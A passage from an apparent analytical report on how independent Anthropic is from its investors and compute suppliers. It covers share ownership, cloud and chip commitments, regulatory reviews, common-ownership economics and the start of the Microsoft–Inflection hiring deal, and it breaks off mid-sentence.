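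Observers disagree about whether the founders or the Trust would win a dispute. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, emphasises the Trust's majority on the board, which is large enough to make Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the same filing that the founders are largely in charge, because they can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. In 2023, OpenAI's staff overturned a board decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees have some formal votes in addition to that leverage. Neither the founders nor the Trust is a supplier, so no supplier has legal control, whichever side would win.

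Investors' formal influence also shrank as Anthropic went public. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board in early October, when holders of voting preferred shares still elected one director of their own. That seat is now filled by the general vote, in which the founders have a majority.

### What Amazon and Google own

After the offering, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google held 13.4%. These figures exclude the 147 million extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks had bought all of them, which lowers each stake by less than 0.2 percentage points.

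Amazon and Google both have very large claims on Anthropic's profits. Lichtenberg puts Amazon's holding at 1.94 billion shares, worth about $161 billion at the offer price of $83, and Google's at 1.77 billion, worth about $147 billion. The seven founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, or roughly 1.7 billion together. So unless Amazon sells, it will earn more from Anthropic's success than the founders, who control the company, will earn together.

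Amazon could own considerably more of Anthropic by converting older, interest-free loans into shares, but it can convert them only while its stake is no more than 12%. Amazon could have waived this cap for the offering and did not. If all its loans converted, Amazon would own about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of Anthropic, and the additional shares would have been worth about $128 billion at the offer price.

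Lichtenberg does not explain how Amazon can own 14.6% under a 12% cap. The cap may be based on a larger share count, such as one that includes shares promised to staff. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of about 13.3 billion, but they would be below 12% of any total above about 16.2 billion.

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google has a similar cap of 14.99%, which it can also waive. A cap that the investor can lift at will does little to protect Anthropic. It probably protects the investor, perhaps from regulators or from accounting rules that apply to larger stakes.

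The loans also connect Amazon's roles as lender and reseller. When they fall due, Amazon can ask for cash or deduct the debt from what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. Because Amazon collects part of Anthropic's income, it is in a stronger position than a lender that has to wait for the borrower to pay. But the shares would be worth far more to Amazon than repayment of the loans, whose face value Zinner gives as $6.2 billion, so Amazon has little reason to demand the money while Anthropic is doing well.

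### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Anthropic has committed to pay these suppliers for years ahead, in most cases whether or not it uses the machines. Five large commitments, each to a single supplier, look like this:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Early exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic can leave if Google commits a serious breach and does not remedy it |
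| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Same as for Google |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Same, and Anthropic can also drop capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either company can leave on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Broadcom | $125.2 billion, before interest | Five-year lease, with deliveries from 2027 | A default can make much of the rent due at once |

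Anthropic's minimum spending commitments to the three cloud companies total $276.2 billion. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that this is about 31% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has signed for in compute and infrastructure. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. Google's minimum had been $114.5 billion in the version of the prospectus published a week earlier. Neither figure includes a further order for computing on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, which Google and others would deliver between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic expects that order to cost $125 billion to $150 billion.

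SpaceXAI is also a rival, since it makes the Grok models. Broadcom, which is not a rival, designs TPUs with Google and has agreed to finance some of the rent on the chips it leases to Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a fee each quarter. Instead of paying cash, Anthropic can give Broadcom up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion over five years. The rate rises to 13% on notes issued during what the agreement calls a breach period, and at that rate the same debt would reach about $1.90 billion.

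Anthropic could lose access to this credit when it most needed it. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, another Reuters report, says certain defaults could make a large part of the lease due immediately and also restrict Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it. Anthropic has put cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that Broadcom's two roles create potential conflicts of interest that could affect Anthropic's access to computing power.

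Banks are also involved in financing the same chips. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a $63 billion arrangement in which a new company will borrow money, buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees part of the chips' later value. A lender may be less patient with a struggling customer than a supplier that hopes for more orders.

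Google and Amazon have also promised Anthropic further investment, subject to conditions. In March 2026, Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion on request until the end of 2030. Anthropic has to meet revenue targets and certain conditions in its compute agreements with other companies, and Google can defer the money if revenue falls short. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as the two companies reach computing capacity milestones under their commercial agreements.

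The offering made these conditions much less important. Google bought about $10 billion of shares alongside it, so Anthropic immediately received half of the money Google had promised, with no more targets to meet for that half. Google's remaining promise is $10 billion. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and Zinner reports that the share sales brought in about $117 billion after costs. The $25 billion that Google and Amazon can still provide is about a tenth of those two amounts combined. Anthropic would miss that money, but a threat to withhold it would not be very serious.

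The suppliers' control over access to customers is probably worth more. Many businesses buy Claude through an existing account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the cloud company keeps a fee. These cloud marketplaces produced 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, according to Lichtenberg, and about 44% between January and September 2026. According to the prospectus, the arrangements also give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". Knowing what a customer pays for Claude could help Google's salespeople when they offer that customer Gemini, though the published accounts don't report that Google passes this information to them.

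### If a supplier withdrew

Losing some suppliers would hurt Anthropic more than losing others. Most published figures are in dollars, not chips or gigawatts, so spending has to stand in for capacity. Sean spreads each minimum cloud commitment evenly over its contract, which gives about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft. SpaceXAI's capacity will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, once all of it is running, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. That is more than the other three combined.

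On these figures, Anthropic would lose about 15% of the capacity it rents from the four if Amazon withdrew, 23% if Google did and 52% if SpaceXAI did. These estimates are crude because Anthropic may spend more than its minimums and a dollar buys different amounts of computing on different chips. The chips leased from Broadcom will also reduce SpaceXAI's share, to about 39% if that lease costs $25 billion a year. Still, Anthropic's largest source of capacity for much of 2027 may be SpaceXAI, a direct competitor that owns no shares in Anthropic and can leave at three months' notice. The initial terms of the two main agreements end in January and March, so both agreements could be over by about the end of June.

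Anthropic would then have to move its work to other machines. Copying a model's weights is easy, but the software that runs them has to suit the chip. Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips have different programming tools and handle memory differently. Engineers also tune a large training run to how its thousands of chips are connected.

Anthropic has done much of this work in advance. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has built software that assigns jobs to Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia chips and AMD chips across its suppliers. The software took years to build. With it, Anthropic could probably move everyday customer requests fairly quickly, at least for models it already runs on more than one kind of chip. Moving a half-finished training run would be harder. Anthropic has not published how long either would take.

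Finding available machines would probably take longer than adapting the software. Anthropic orders capacity well before it expects to use it, which suggests that it cannot easily get large amounts at short notice. It might keep serving customers by giving up research and training, but it would then fall behind. A hospital using Claude might hardly notice, but the delay would matter to anyone counting on Anthropic to match what Google had just built.

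The contracts protect Anthropic less than their size suggests. They make it expensive for Anthropic to leave, but the published accounts are much less clear about what Google or Amazon would owe if it failed to deliver. If Amazon switched off its machines without a legal excuse, Anthropic could presumably stop paying and sue, but damages awarded several years later would come too late to replace the computing power it needed for training. A supplier is more likely to deliver late or keep the best new chips for itself. The prospectus warns that the cloud companies may put their own needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested."

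Amazon and Google also have good reasons to keep supplying Anthropic. Anthropic's minimum commitment makes up about 19% of the roughly $578 billion in orders that Amazon's cloud business had yet to fulfil at the end of September. Cutting Anthropic off would put that income at risk and reduce the value of Amazon's stake, which is worth more than the whole contract. SpaceXAI would also lose income by cutting Anthropic off, but it has no disclosed stake. A supplier might accept such losses to slow a rival at a decisive moment, but only if it valued the lead very highly.

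### What the published record leaves out

Anthropic published its agreements with Google, Amazon and Broadcom with large parts blacked out. According to Rijo, the missing items include the price of a group of chips, the revenue targets set by Google, the capacity thresholds for Amazon's funding and several of the prices at which loans convert into shares. US rules let companies omit details that they treat as confidential and consider immaterial to investors. Some of these details matter a great deal for judging independence. For example, Google can choose whether to pay if Anthropic narrowly misses a revenue target, but has almost no power over Anthropic if the target is easily beaten.

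The companies on the other side of these deals fill few of the gaps. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings with the US securities regulator. It identified eighteen ties, counting an investment and a supply contract with the same company separately, and found only four that both sides named. The prospectus never mentions Akamai, a cloud company to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion. Even when both sides disclose a tie, they can describe it differently. For example, Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differ by $15.7 billion.

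### What regulators found

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition agency, ordered five companies to hand over non-public information about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. FTC staff published their findings a year later.

They found that the partnerships gave investors shares, some revenue-sharing and "consultation, control, and exclusivity rights" over the developers, and committed the developers to spending billions of dollars on the investor's cloud. More than one partnership limited the developer's freedom to work with other cloud companies. The investors also received technical and business information, which one of them described as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". Another internal document shows that a cloud company expected to learn the "art" of refining models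 sooner through a partnership than by waiting for its own models to mature.

The study shows that an investor without a majority of votes can obtain rights a shareholder would not ordinarily have. It provides much less evidence about Anthropic, because the staff combined their findings across the partnerships, so the control rights could be mostly Microsoft's. The study also describes contracts from before January 2025, and Anthropic has since signed new agreements with both investors.

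Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the study because it shed light on the partnerships, but opposed including its fifth section, on their possible effects. In the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Holyoak joined, Ferguson called that section speculation and advised readers to skip it or treat it with "tremendous skepticism", since the study was short and covered only three partnerships.

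The criticism is fair when applied to the section's forecasts, such as the possibility that cloud companies would restrict developers' access to computing power. It applies less to the contract terms and internal documents quoted there, which are evidence whether or not the predictions are sound. Ferguson did not think the partnerships were harmless, either. He said in the same statement that the FTC must ensure large technology companies do not control AI innovators to blunt competition from them.

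The UK's CMA examined Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic in 2024 and let both stand, for different reasons. In September it found that it could not review Amazon's deal, because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and the two companies together did not reach the required 25% share of any relevant UK supply. It therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence. In November it found that Google's partnership had not given Google material influence over Anthropic.

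Only the Google decision is evidence of independence. The Amazon decision rested on Anthropic's low UK sales at the time. Anthropic's revenue has since grown to $17 billion in a single quarter, so a new deal would very probably fall within the CMA's jurisdiction. The Google decision is also out of date, because it came before Google's financing agreement of March 2026 and the $121.3 billion supply contract, which could count towards material influence. The CMA could well reach the same answer today, since Google has no vote and Anthropic has many other suppliers, but its 2024 decision does not establish that.

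### How much independence the missing votes buy

The argument that Anthropic is independent can draw on its conduct as well as its share classes. Anthropic has repeatedly acted against its investors' commercial interests. It rents computing from each investor's competitors and sells Claude to businesses that might otherwise buy Gemini or Nova. It has also begun Anthropic Direct, a plan to lease computing in data centres that other partners will run for it. Forlini describes the plan as a way for Anthropic to depend less on its competitors. The CMA gave weight to this kind of conduct when it judged OpenAI's independence from Microsoft.

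The opposing view is that a supplier can have influence without votes. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it opened its study, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its partners are also investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and that the resulting conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so this is weak evidence that any particular conflict is severe. But the suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares don't. Zinner points out that the existence of these rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

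The two views are compatible. Neither Google nor Amazon can direct Anthropic to release a model, cancel one or replace its chief executive, but either could make some of Anthropic's plans slower or more expensive. The evidence that either has put pressure on Anthropic is much weaker than it was for Microsoft and OpenAI, where the CMA had internal documents and complaints from OpenAI. This may be because Google and Amazon have not done so, or because nobody with access to the documents has published a case where they did.

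Having several suppliers protects Anthropic quite well against a dispute with one of them. If Amazon threatened to withhold chips to get better terms, Anthropic could move some of its work to Google or Microsoft, which would welcome the business. Amazon therefore has less reason to make the threat. OpenAI had no alternative supplier to turn to in 2023.

The protection is weaker against problems that affect several suppliers at once. In a chip shortage, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI would all want more of their own capacity, and each would be tempted to serve its own models first. A government could also act against all of them, which Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has made easier to imagine.

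The suppliers are also less separate from one another than their names suggest. The machines Anthropic leases from Broadcom run on TPUs, as will those in the large order for 2028 to 2031. Anthropic Direct will therefore reduce Anthropic's dependence on Google's data centres much more than its dependence on Google's chip designs. It is unclear whether Google could delay chips that Broadcom supplies. Because Google's remaining funding for Anthropic depends partly on Anthropic's compute agreements with other companies, a dispute with one of those companies could also cost Anthropic some of that funding.

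A customer can be more exposed to a single supplier than Anthropic is. For example, a hospital that keeps Claude as a backup for Gemini but buys both through Google's cloud could lose both to one outage or one cancelled account. Buying Claude through Amazon or directly from Anthropic would reduce that risk, provided the hospital also checked whose machines were running it.

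## Investors that own parts of several developers

Amazon, the largest shareholder in Anthropic, also owns about 5% of OpenAI. Microsoft, the largest shareholder in OpenAI, owns a small part of Anthropic. Nvidia, whose chips both developers use, owns part of each. None of the three can command both developers. But an investor that profits from two competitors may prefer that they compete less, and the developers are less independent if that preference affects what they do.

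### Who owns parts of several developers

Most of these ties are recent. When *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) mapped 300 relationships among 25 companies in the AI supply chain, neither Microsoft nor Nvidia had invested in Anthropic. By November 2025 they had announced $15 billion of funding for it, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. It had paid the full amount by the end of July, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which relays a Financial Times report.

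Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, estimated several of the other stakes in March 2026, mostly by dividing each company's investment by the developer's valuation. The table combines those estimates with later figures where they exist. Its last column shows what each investor would gain or lose through its shares if a customer switched from OpenAI to Anthropic, moving $100 of profit from one to the other.

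| Investor | Share of OpenAI | Share of Anthropic | If $100 of profit moves to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About 5% (July 2026) | 14.6% (November 2026) | Gains $9.60 |
| Microsoft | 23% to 27% (2026) | About 1.3% (March 2026) | Loses $21.70 to $25.70 |
| Nvidia | About 4% (March 2026) | About 2.6% (March 2026) | Loses $1.40 |

Amazon and Microsoft each still have a clear favourite. Nvidia is close to indifferent, and probably cares much more about selling chips to both.

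Some of these figures are uncertain. Siegler expected Microsoft's share of OpenAI to fall to 23% when OpenAI sold new shares in early 2026, but a summary of Microsoft's annual report for the year to June still gave 27%. Later funding rounds have diluted Microsoft's and Nvidia's stakes in Anthropic, although both companies also bought shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside Anthropic's November offering. According to Lichtenberg, about $16 billion of that sale went to companies other than Google. Even if one company had bought all $16 billion, its stake would have grown by only about 1.5 percentage points.

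The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, lists Google among the companies with stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. This is doubtful, since Google is not among the five large technology investors in OpenAI that Siegler names. But in 2015 Google and the fund manager Fidelity together paid $1 billion for just under 10% of SpaceX, which has since absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok models. If Google has kept its shares, it profits from Gemini, Claude and Grok.

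Many investment funds also own parts of more than one developer. At least 95 investors, including the venture capital firms Sequoia and Founders Fund, have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. That is roughly a third of Anthropic's investors and two fifths of OpenAI's. KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic* lists D1 Capital, which owns shares in SpaceX as well as Anthropic, and Fidelity, which co-led a $13 billion Anthropic round in 2025.

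Venture capital firms used to avoid backing direct competitors, because they usually took a large stake in a young company, joined its board and learned its plans. When the talent manager Guy Oseary wanted to invest in Anthropic around 2023, his firm already owned part of OpenAI, so it asked both companies' chief executives for permission. The Information reported that OpenAI later asked investors in its $6.6 billion round of 2024 not to fund Anthropic, xAI and some other developers, though the request was not binding. Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reported that Sequoia, which first backed OpenAI in 2021, and Altimeter, which had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever, both expected to invest in Anthropic anyway.

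Most of the stakes are small, so the number 95 is less alarming than it sounds. Lightspeed and ICONIQ led some of Anthropic's main funding rounds, yet each owns only 1% to 2% of the company, according to the Korean news report *앤트로픽 '몸값' 2조달러 기대…지분 1%만 가져도 27조원* (정, 2026). By comparison, the venture firm Accel owned 11.4% of Facebook when Facebook went public. Some of the 95 bought their shares from employees or earlier investors and may never have dealt with the developer.

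All of these are active investors, meaning that somebody chose the company and may try to influence it. Index funds are passive. They buy and hold every company in a stock market index in proportion to its size, whatever they think of its strategy. Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street run the largest ones. *The Specter of the Giant Three* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) found that the three managers together held more than a fifth of the average company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They are therefore big shareholders in Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. A manager with 7% of Alphabet already has an indirect interest of about 0.9% in Anthropic, and its funds will buy Anthropic's own shares as indexes add them.

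Some fund managers, such as Capital Group, run mutual funds that own shares in many large American companies and also invest directly in AI developers. Capital Group co-led one of Anthropic's funding rounds, according to GIC, the Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, which also co-led the round.

### What owning part of a competitor does to incentives

Suppose a company earns a profit P from its own business and owns a fraction b of a competitor that earns R. The company's total gain is P + bR, so it bears a fraction b of whatever the competitor loses.

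Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so b is 0.134. If Gemini takes a customer worth $100 of profit from Claude, Google earns the $100 but loses $13.40 through its Anthropic shares. Its net gain is $86.60, so it has less reason to compete than it would without the shares. Anthropic owns no part of Google, so it would gain the full $100 by winning the customer back, and its motive to compete is unchanged.

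Google's lack of votes does not change this sum, because its shares earn the same profits as voting shares. The tie can matter even if Google does not influence Anthropic, because it affects Google's own decision.

A motive that is 13% weaker will rarely change a decision about a single customer. The stake matters more when Anthropic would lose far more than Google would gain. For example, cutting the price of Gemini might earn Google an extra $50 million but force Anthropic to match the cut for all its customers and lose $500 million. Google would make that cut if it owned no Anthropic shares, but with its stake it would lose $67 million on the shares and end up $17 million worse off. Google's shares should deter it from an otherwise profitable move only if Anthropic's loss is more than about seven and a half times Google's gain. A price war could meet that condition, but releasing a better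 model that wins customers probably would not.

The stake is large enough for Google's executives to notice. Lichtenberg reports that Alphabet has recorded an unrealised gain of $117 billion on it.

### When the same investor owns part of both

Working out the effect of a shared investor is harder, because the investor does not run either company. O'Brien and Salop (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, gave the standard model. They assume that managers try to please their shareholders, that they care most about the shareholders with the most control, and that those shareholders care about everything they own. The model uses four quantities:

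- βᵢⱼ is the fraction of company j's profit that goes to investor i.
- γᵢⱼ is how much control investor i has over company j, from 0 to 1.
- λⱼₖ is how much company j's managers value a dollar of company k's profit, compared with a dollar of their own.
- sⱼ is company j's share of the market, in per cent.

The weight on a competitor's profit is then:

λⱼₖ = Σᵢ γᵢⱼβᵢₖ ÷ Σᵢ γᵢⱼβᵢⱼ

The top of the fraction adds up the interest that company j's shareholders have in company k, counting each shareholder according to its control over j. The bottom does the same for their interest in j. If nobody with any control over j owns part of k, the weight is 0 and the companies compete normally. If the weight is 1, j's managers behave as if the two companies had merged.

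These weights go into a measure of concentration, the modified Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

MHHI = Σⱼ Σₖ sⱼsₖλⱼₖ

This index multiplies the market shares of each pair of companies by each other and by the weight, then adds up the results. Each company is also paired with itself, with a weight of 1. Without shared owners, all other weights are zero, so the result is the ordinary index that competition authorities use, the sum of the squared market shares.

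Suppose companies X and Y each have half the market. One fund owns 40% of X and 20% of Y, a different founder owns the rest of each, and control is proportional to shares. The weight X puts on Y's profit is (0.4 × 0.2) ÷ (0.4² + 0.6²), or about 0.15. The weight Y puts on X's profit is (0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2² + 0.8²), or about 0.12. The ordinary index is 50² + 50² = 5,000. The fund's stakes add 50 × 50 × (0.15 + 0.12), or about 680 with unrounded weights, so the modified index is about 5,680. A full merger would bring it to 10,000.

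By the same method, Google's stake in Anthropic raises concentration much less than a merger would. If five developers each had a fifth of the market, the ordinary index would be 2,000. Google's stake would add 20 × 20 × 0.134, or about 54, while merging the two companies would add 800.

The model can also produce strange results. Suppose that a fund owns 10% of X and 10% of Y, and that thousands of small shareholders, each with shares in only one company, own the rest. Each small shareholder has almost no control, so the fund accounts for almost all of both the numerator and the denominator. The weight therefore comes out close to 1, which would mean that the two companies act as one. This result depends on assuming that control is proportional to shares and that scattered shareholders count for nearly nothing. If those assumptions are doubtful, so are large estimates that rest on them.

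At Anthropic, the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose the directors. As long as neither the founders nor the Trust own a significant part of a competitor, and the funds have no real control, Anthropic puts no weight on OpenAI's profit, however many funds own both companies. OpenAI's non-profit foundation likewise chooses OpenAI's board. At Alphabet, the two founders have a majority of the votes, so the index funds have less influence than the size of their shareholdings suggests.

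### What the evidence shows

The best-known study, *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018), used American airline ticket prices from 2001 to 2014. Different airlines fly different routes, so a change in who owns the airlines affects some routes more than others. The study compared each route with itself over time and found that fares rose when common ownership did. It estimated that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been if the airlines had separate owners.

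Azar and colleagues also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another large fund manager. The deal combined two large holdings of airline shares for reasons that had little to do with airlines. Fares rose more on routes where combining those holdings would have increased common ownership more.

The main objection is that the modified index mixes ownership with market shares, which can change along with fares for many reasons other than ownership, such as a competitor leaving a route. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022), in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, separated the parts of the index and found that the correlation with fares came from market shares, not from ownership or control. Kennedy, O'Brien (who had helped to build the model) and colleagues (2017), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, used the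 ownership weights on their own and found no evidence that they raised fares.

Research on other industries has also mostly failed to find higher prices. *Common Ownership and Competition in Product Markets* (Koch, Panayides and Thomas, 2021) found effects on profits and prices close to zero across American industries. *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry* (Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, 2021) tested whether cereal makers set prices as if they valued each other's profits, and found that prices fitted better with each company pursuing only its own profit.

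Nobody has shown that index fund managers ask airlines to raise fares. *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (Antón, Ederer and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the funds' ownership could lead to higher fares without such a request. Shareholders often tie managers' pay to the company's results so that they compete hard. Investors that own the whole industry have less reason to insist on this, and managers with weaker incentives may do less to cut costs and win customers. The study found that executives' pay depended less on performance at companies with more common ownership. It also compared companies before and after a competitor joined the S&P 500, which brings in index funds for reasons unrelated to executives' pay. This evidence makes the explanation plausible, but it concerns pay, and the link from pay to prices comes mainly from the study's model.

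Together, these studies give little reason to think that index funds make large companies act like a single company. They are much less informative about Google and Anthropic, because Google owns part of Anthropic and does not need an outside shareholder to pass on its wishes.

### What carries over to AI developers

Airlines are a mature business, and competitors can raise profits immediately by flying less and charging more. OpenAI and Anthropic are growing fast and spending heavily to be in a strong position years from now. A developer that competed less hard to please a shared investor might save some money this year but fall a generation of models behind.

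This does not remove the effect of a cross-holding, since the same calculation applies to future profits. Suppose that either Google or Anthropic will lead the industry in five years and earn an extra $500 billion from doing so. If Anthropic led, Google would gain $67 billion through its stake, which is $433 billion less than if Google led. The stake therefore reduces Google's incentive to win, but the incentive is still very large.

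Shared investors seem to have little influence through managers' pay. Each of Anthropic's founders owns shares worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, so their wealth depends heavily on how Anthropic does, and a shared investor would find it hard to make them care less about its success.

A study of drug start-ups is probably a better guide than the one on airlines, because it covers young companies that need money for research. Li, Liu and Taylor (2023), in *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, followed individual drug projects at venture-backed companies. When a venture firm owned shares in two start-ups with similar projects, it was more likely to hold back the one that was behind, by withholding money or steering it towards something else. The effect was stronger where the venture firm had a bigger stake. Some of this was useful because it avoided paying for the same research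 twice.

A fund with 1% or 2% of Anthropic could not block a training run by refusing to pay for it. Anthropic raised money from about 300 investors even before it went public, and others would have replaced any one that refused. A new developer trying to reach the frontier could be in a much weaker position. If its main backer also had a large stake in OpenAI, the backer might decline to fund a direct challenge to OpenAI or push the new company into a narrower business. Common ownership could then reduce the number of frontier developers by preventing one from appearing, an effect that would not show up in a count of existing developers.

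*Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (López and Vives, 2019) shows that shared owners can also want more research when much of what one company learns leaks to its competitors. A company normally ignores the benefit to its competitors, but an investor who owns part of both takes it into account. AI researchers change employers often and copy each other's published methods, so the leaks may well be large enough to matter.

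The same reasoning could apply to safety. If an accident at one developer led governments to restrict all of them, an investor in several would lose on every stake, so it would have more reason to want caution than an owner of just one. Such an investor would also gain more if the whole industry grew quickly. There is little evidence on which matters more to these investors.

### Information and shared directors

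An investor in two developers can affect them, even if it has no votes in either, by carrying information between them. A fund deciding whether to invest another billion dollars may ask about revenue, costs and the next model. Even if it never repeats a secret, what it learns from one developer can still influence its advice to the other.

Developers can limit this by telling investors less. Sam Altman said in a court filing that OpenAI had told its investors they would lose access to its confidential information if they made non-passive investments in competitors. This rule depends on investors disclosing what they own and on OpenAI noticing when they don't.

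Sharing information can help the companies involved. Eldar and Grennan (2024), in *Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth*, studied changes in American state law that reduced directors' legal risk when they worked with companies pursuing similar opportunities. Venture investors then joined more boards within the same industry, and the start-ups they connected raised more money and failed less often. But connected companies may also come to know and believe the same things, which could be a drawback for anyone who wants several developers to make separate judgements.

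In the United States, Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 competition law, forbids the same person to be a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions for small companies and small amounts of competing sales. Regulators don't have to show that the overlap did harm. They also argue that an investment firm breaks the law if it puts a different employee on each board, because both employees represent the firm.

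Regulators have long been interested in overlaps between technology companies. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board in August 2009. By then the two companies had begun to compete in phones, and the FTC was examining their shared directors. In AI, Reid Hoffman was on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI until March 2023, although Microsoft had not appointed him to OpenAI's board.

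The ban in section 8 does not cover ownership. Schmidt is now one of Anthropic's best-known individual investors, according to KSL, and could buy shares in any of its competitors without breaking section 8. The ban also does not mention people who attend board meetings without a vote, as Microsoft's observer at OpenAI once did, or investors who talk to management privately. It blocks the most visible way of coordinating two developers and leaves most other ways to contracts and general competition law.

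### Whether shared investors make developers less independent

People who think shared investors do not matter have a strong argument besides the small size of the stakes, which is that there might be fewer frontier developers without shared investors. More than 20 venture firms rejected Anthropic's early pitch, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and developers later needed more money than most such firms could provide. If every investor could back only one developer, the first to attract the richest investors might have left the others short of money. OpenAI's 2024 request to its investors would have moved the industry closer to that situation if they had all complied. On this view, the 95 shared investors are a sign that OpenAI could not keep capital from its rivals.

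The argument fits what investors have done. Sequoia had owned part of OpenAI for about five years when it became one of the lead investors in a $65 billion round for Anthropic. If Sequoia mainly wanted to protect OpenAI's profits, it would hardly have helped raise that much money for OpenAI's closest competitor. It seems more likely that Sequoia did not know which developer would win and wanted shares in both. Its investment strengthened competition between them, whatever Sequoia might have preferred once both were rich.

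Investors that own parts of two developers cannot easily merge them. *Cross-Ownership, Returns, and Voting in Mergers* (Matvos and Ostrovsky, 2008) found that funds with shares in both the buyer and the target were more willing to vote for mergers that looked bad for the buyer, because they gained on their shares in the target. Funds that own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic might vote the same way on a merger between them. But Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the shareholder vote, so the funds could not force a merger through.

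The argument is much less convincing for Google. It could have helped finance Anthropic without keeping a 13.4% interest in its profits, for instance by lending it money at a fixed rate. The stake slightly weakens Google's reason to compete with Anthropic, and Anthropic's share structure doesn't change that. Amazon and Microsoft have similar mixed motives wherever their own models compete with those of a developer they partly own.

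Shared investors can also make two developers fail together. If investors lost faith in AI, many of the same funds would stop funding both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia might cut back too. Anthropic could last for some time on the money from its public offering, but OpenAI had not yet gone public and still depended more on private investors. A business that kept an OpenAI model as a backup for Claude would therefore have less protection against a financial crash than against a cyberattack on one of the two companies.

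## Microsoft and Inflection: a company that survived after its developers left

A shared investor or supplier can make two developers less separate, but both go on building models. Inflection AI, an American start-up, has not competed at the frontier since March 2024, when most of the people who built its models moved to Microsoft. It still exists, owns its technology and has its own chief executive. The move therefore left the number of companies unchanged, but it probably reduced the number of organisations that could train a frontier model by one.

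### The deal of March 2024

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in 2022. The next year it raised $1.3 billion at a $4 billion valuation and released Pi, a free chatbot it promoted as emotionally intelligent. It trained its own models on what it called "one of the largest computing clusters in the world". *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the UK CMA's decision on the deal, describes Pi as broadly comparable to many competitors in general intelligence and accuracy. Inflection therefore had a reasonable claim to be a frontier developer. But few people used Pi, and Suleyman said the company had not found an effective business model.

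On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 employees. Four other agreements came with the jobs. The prices come from a source who spoke to Bloomberg, in Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million* (2024):

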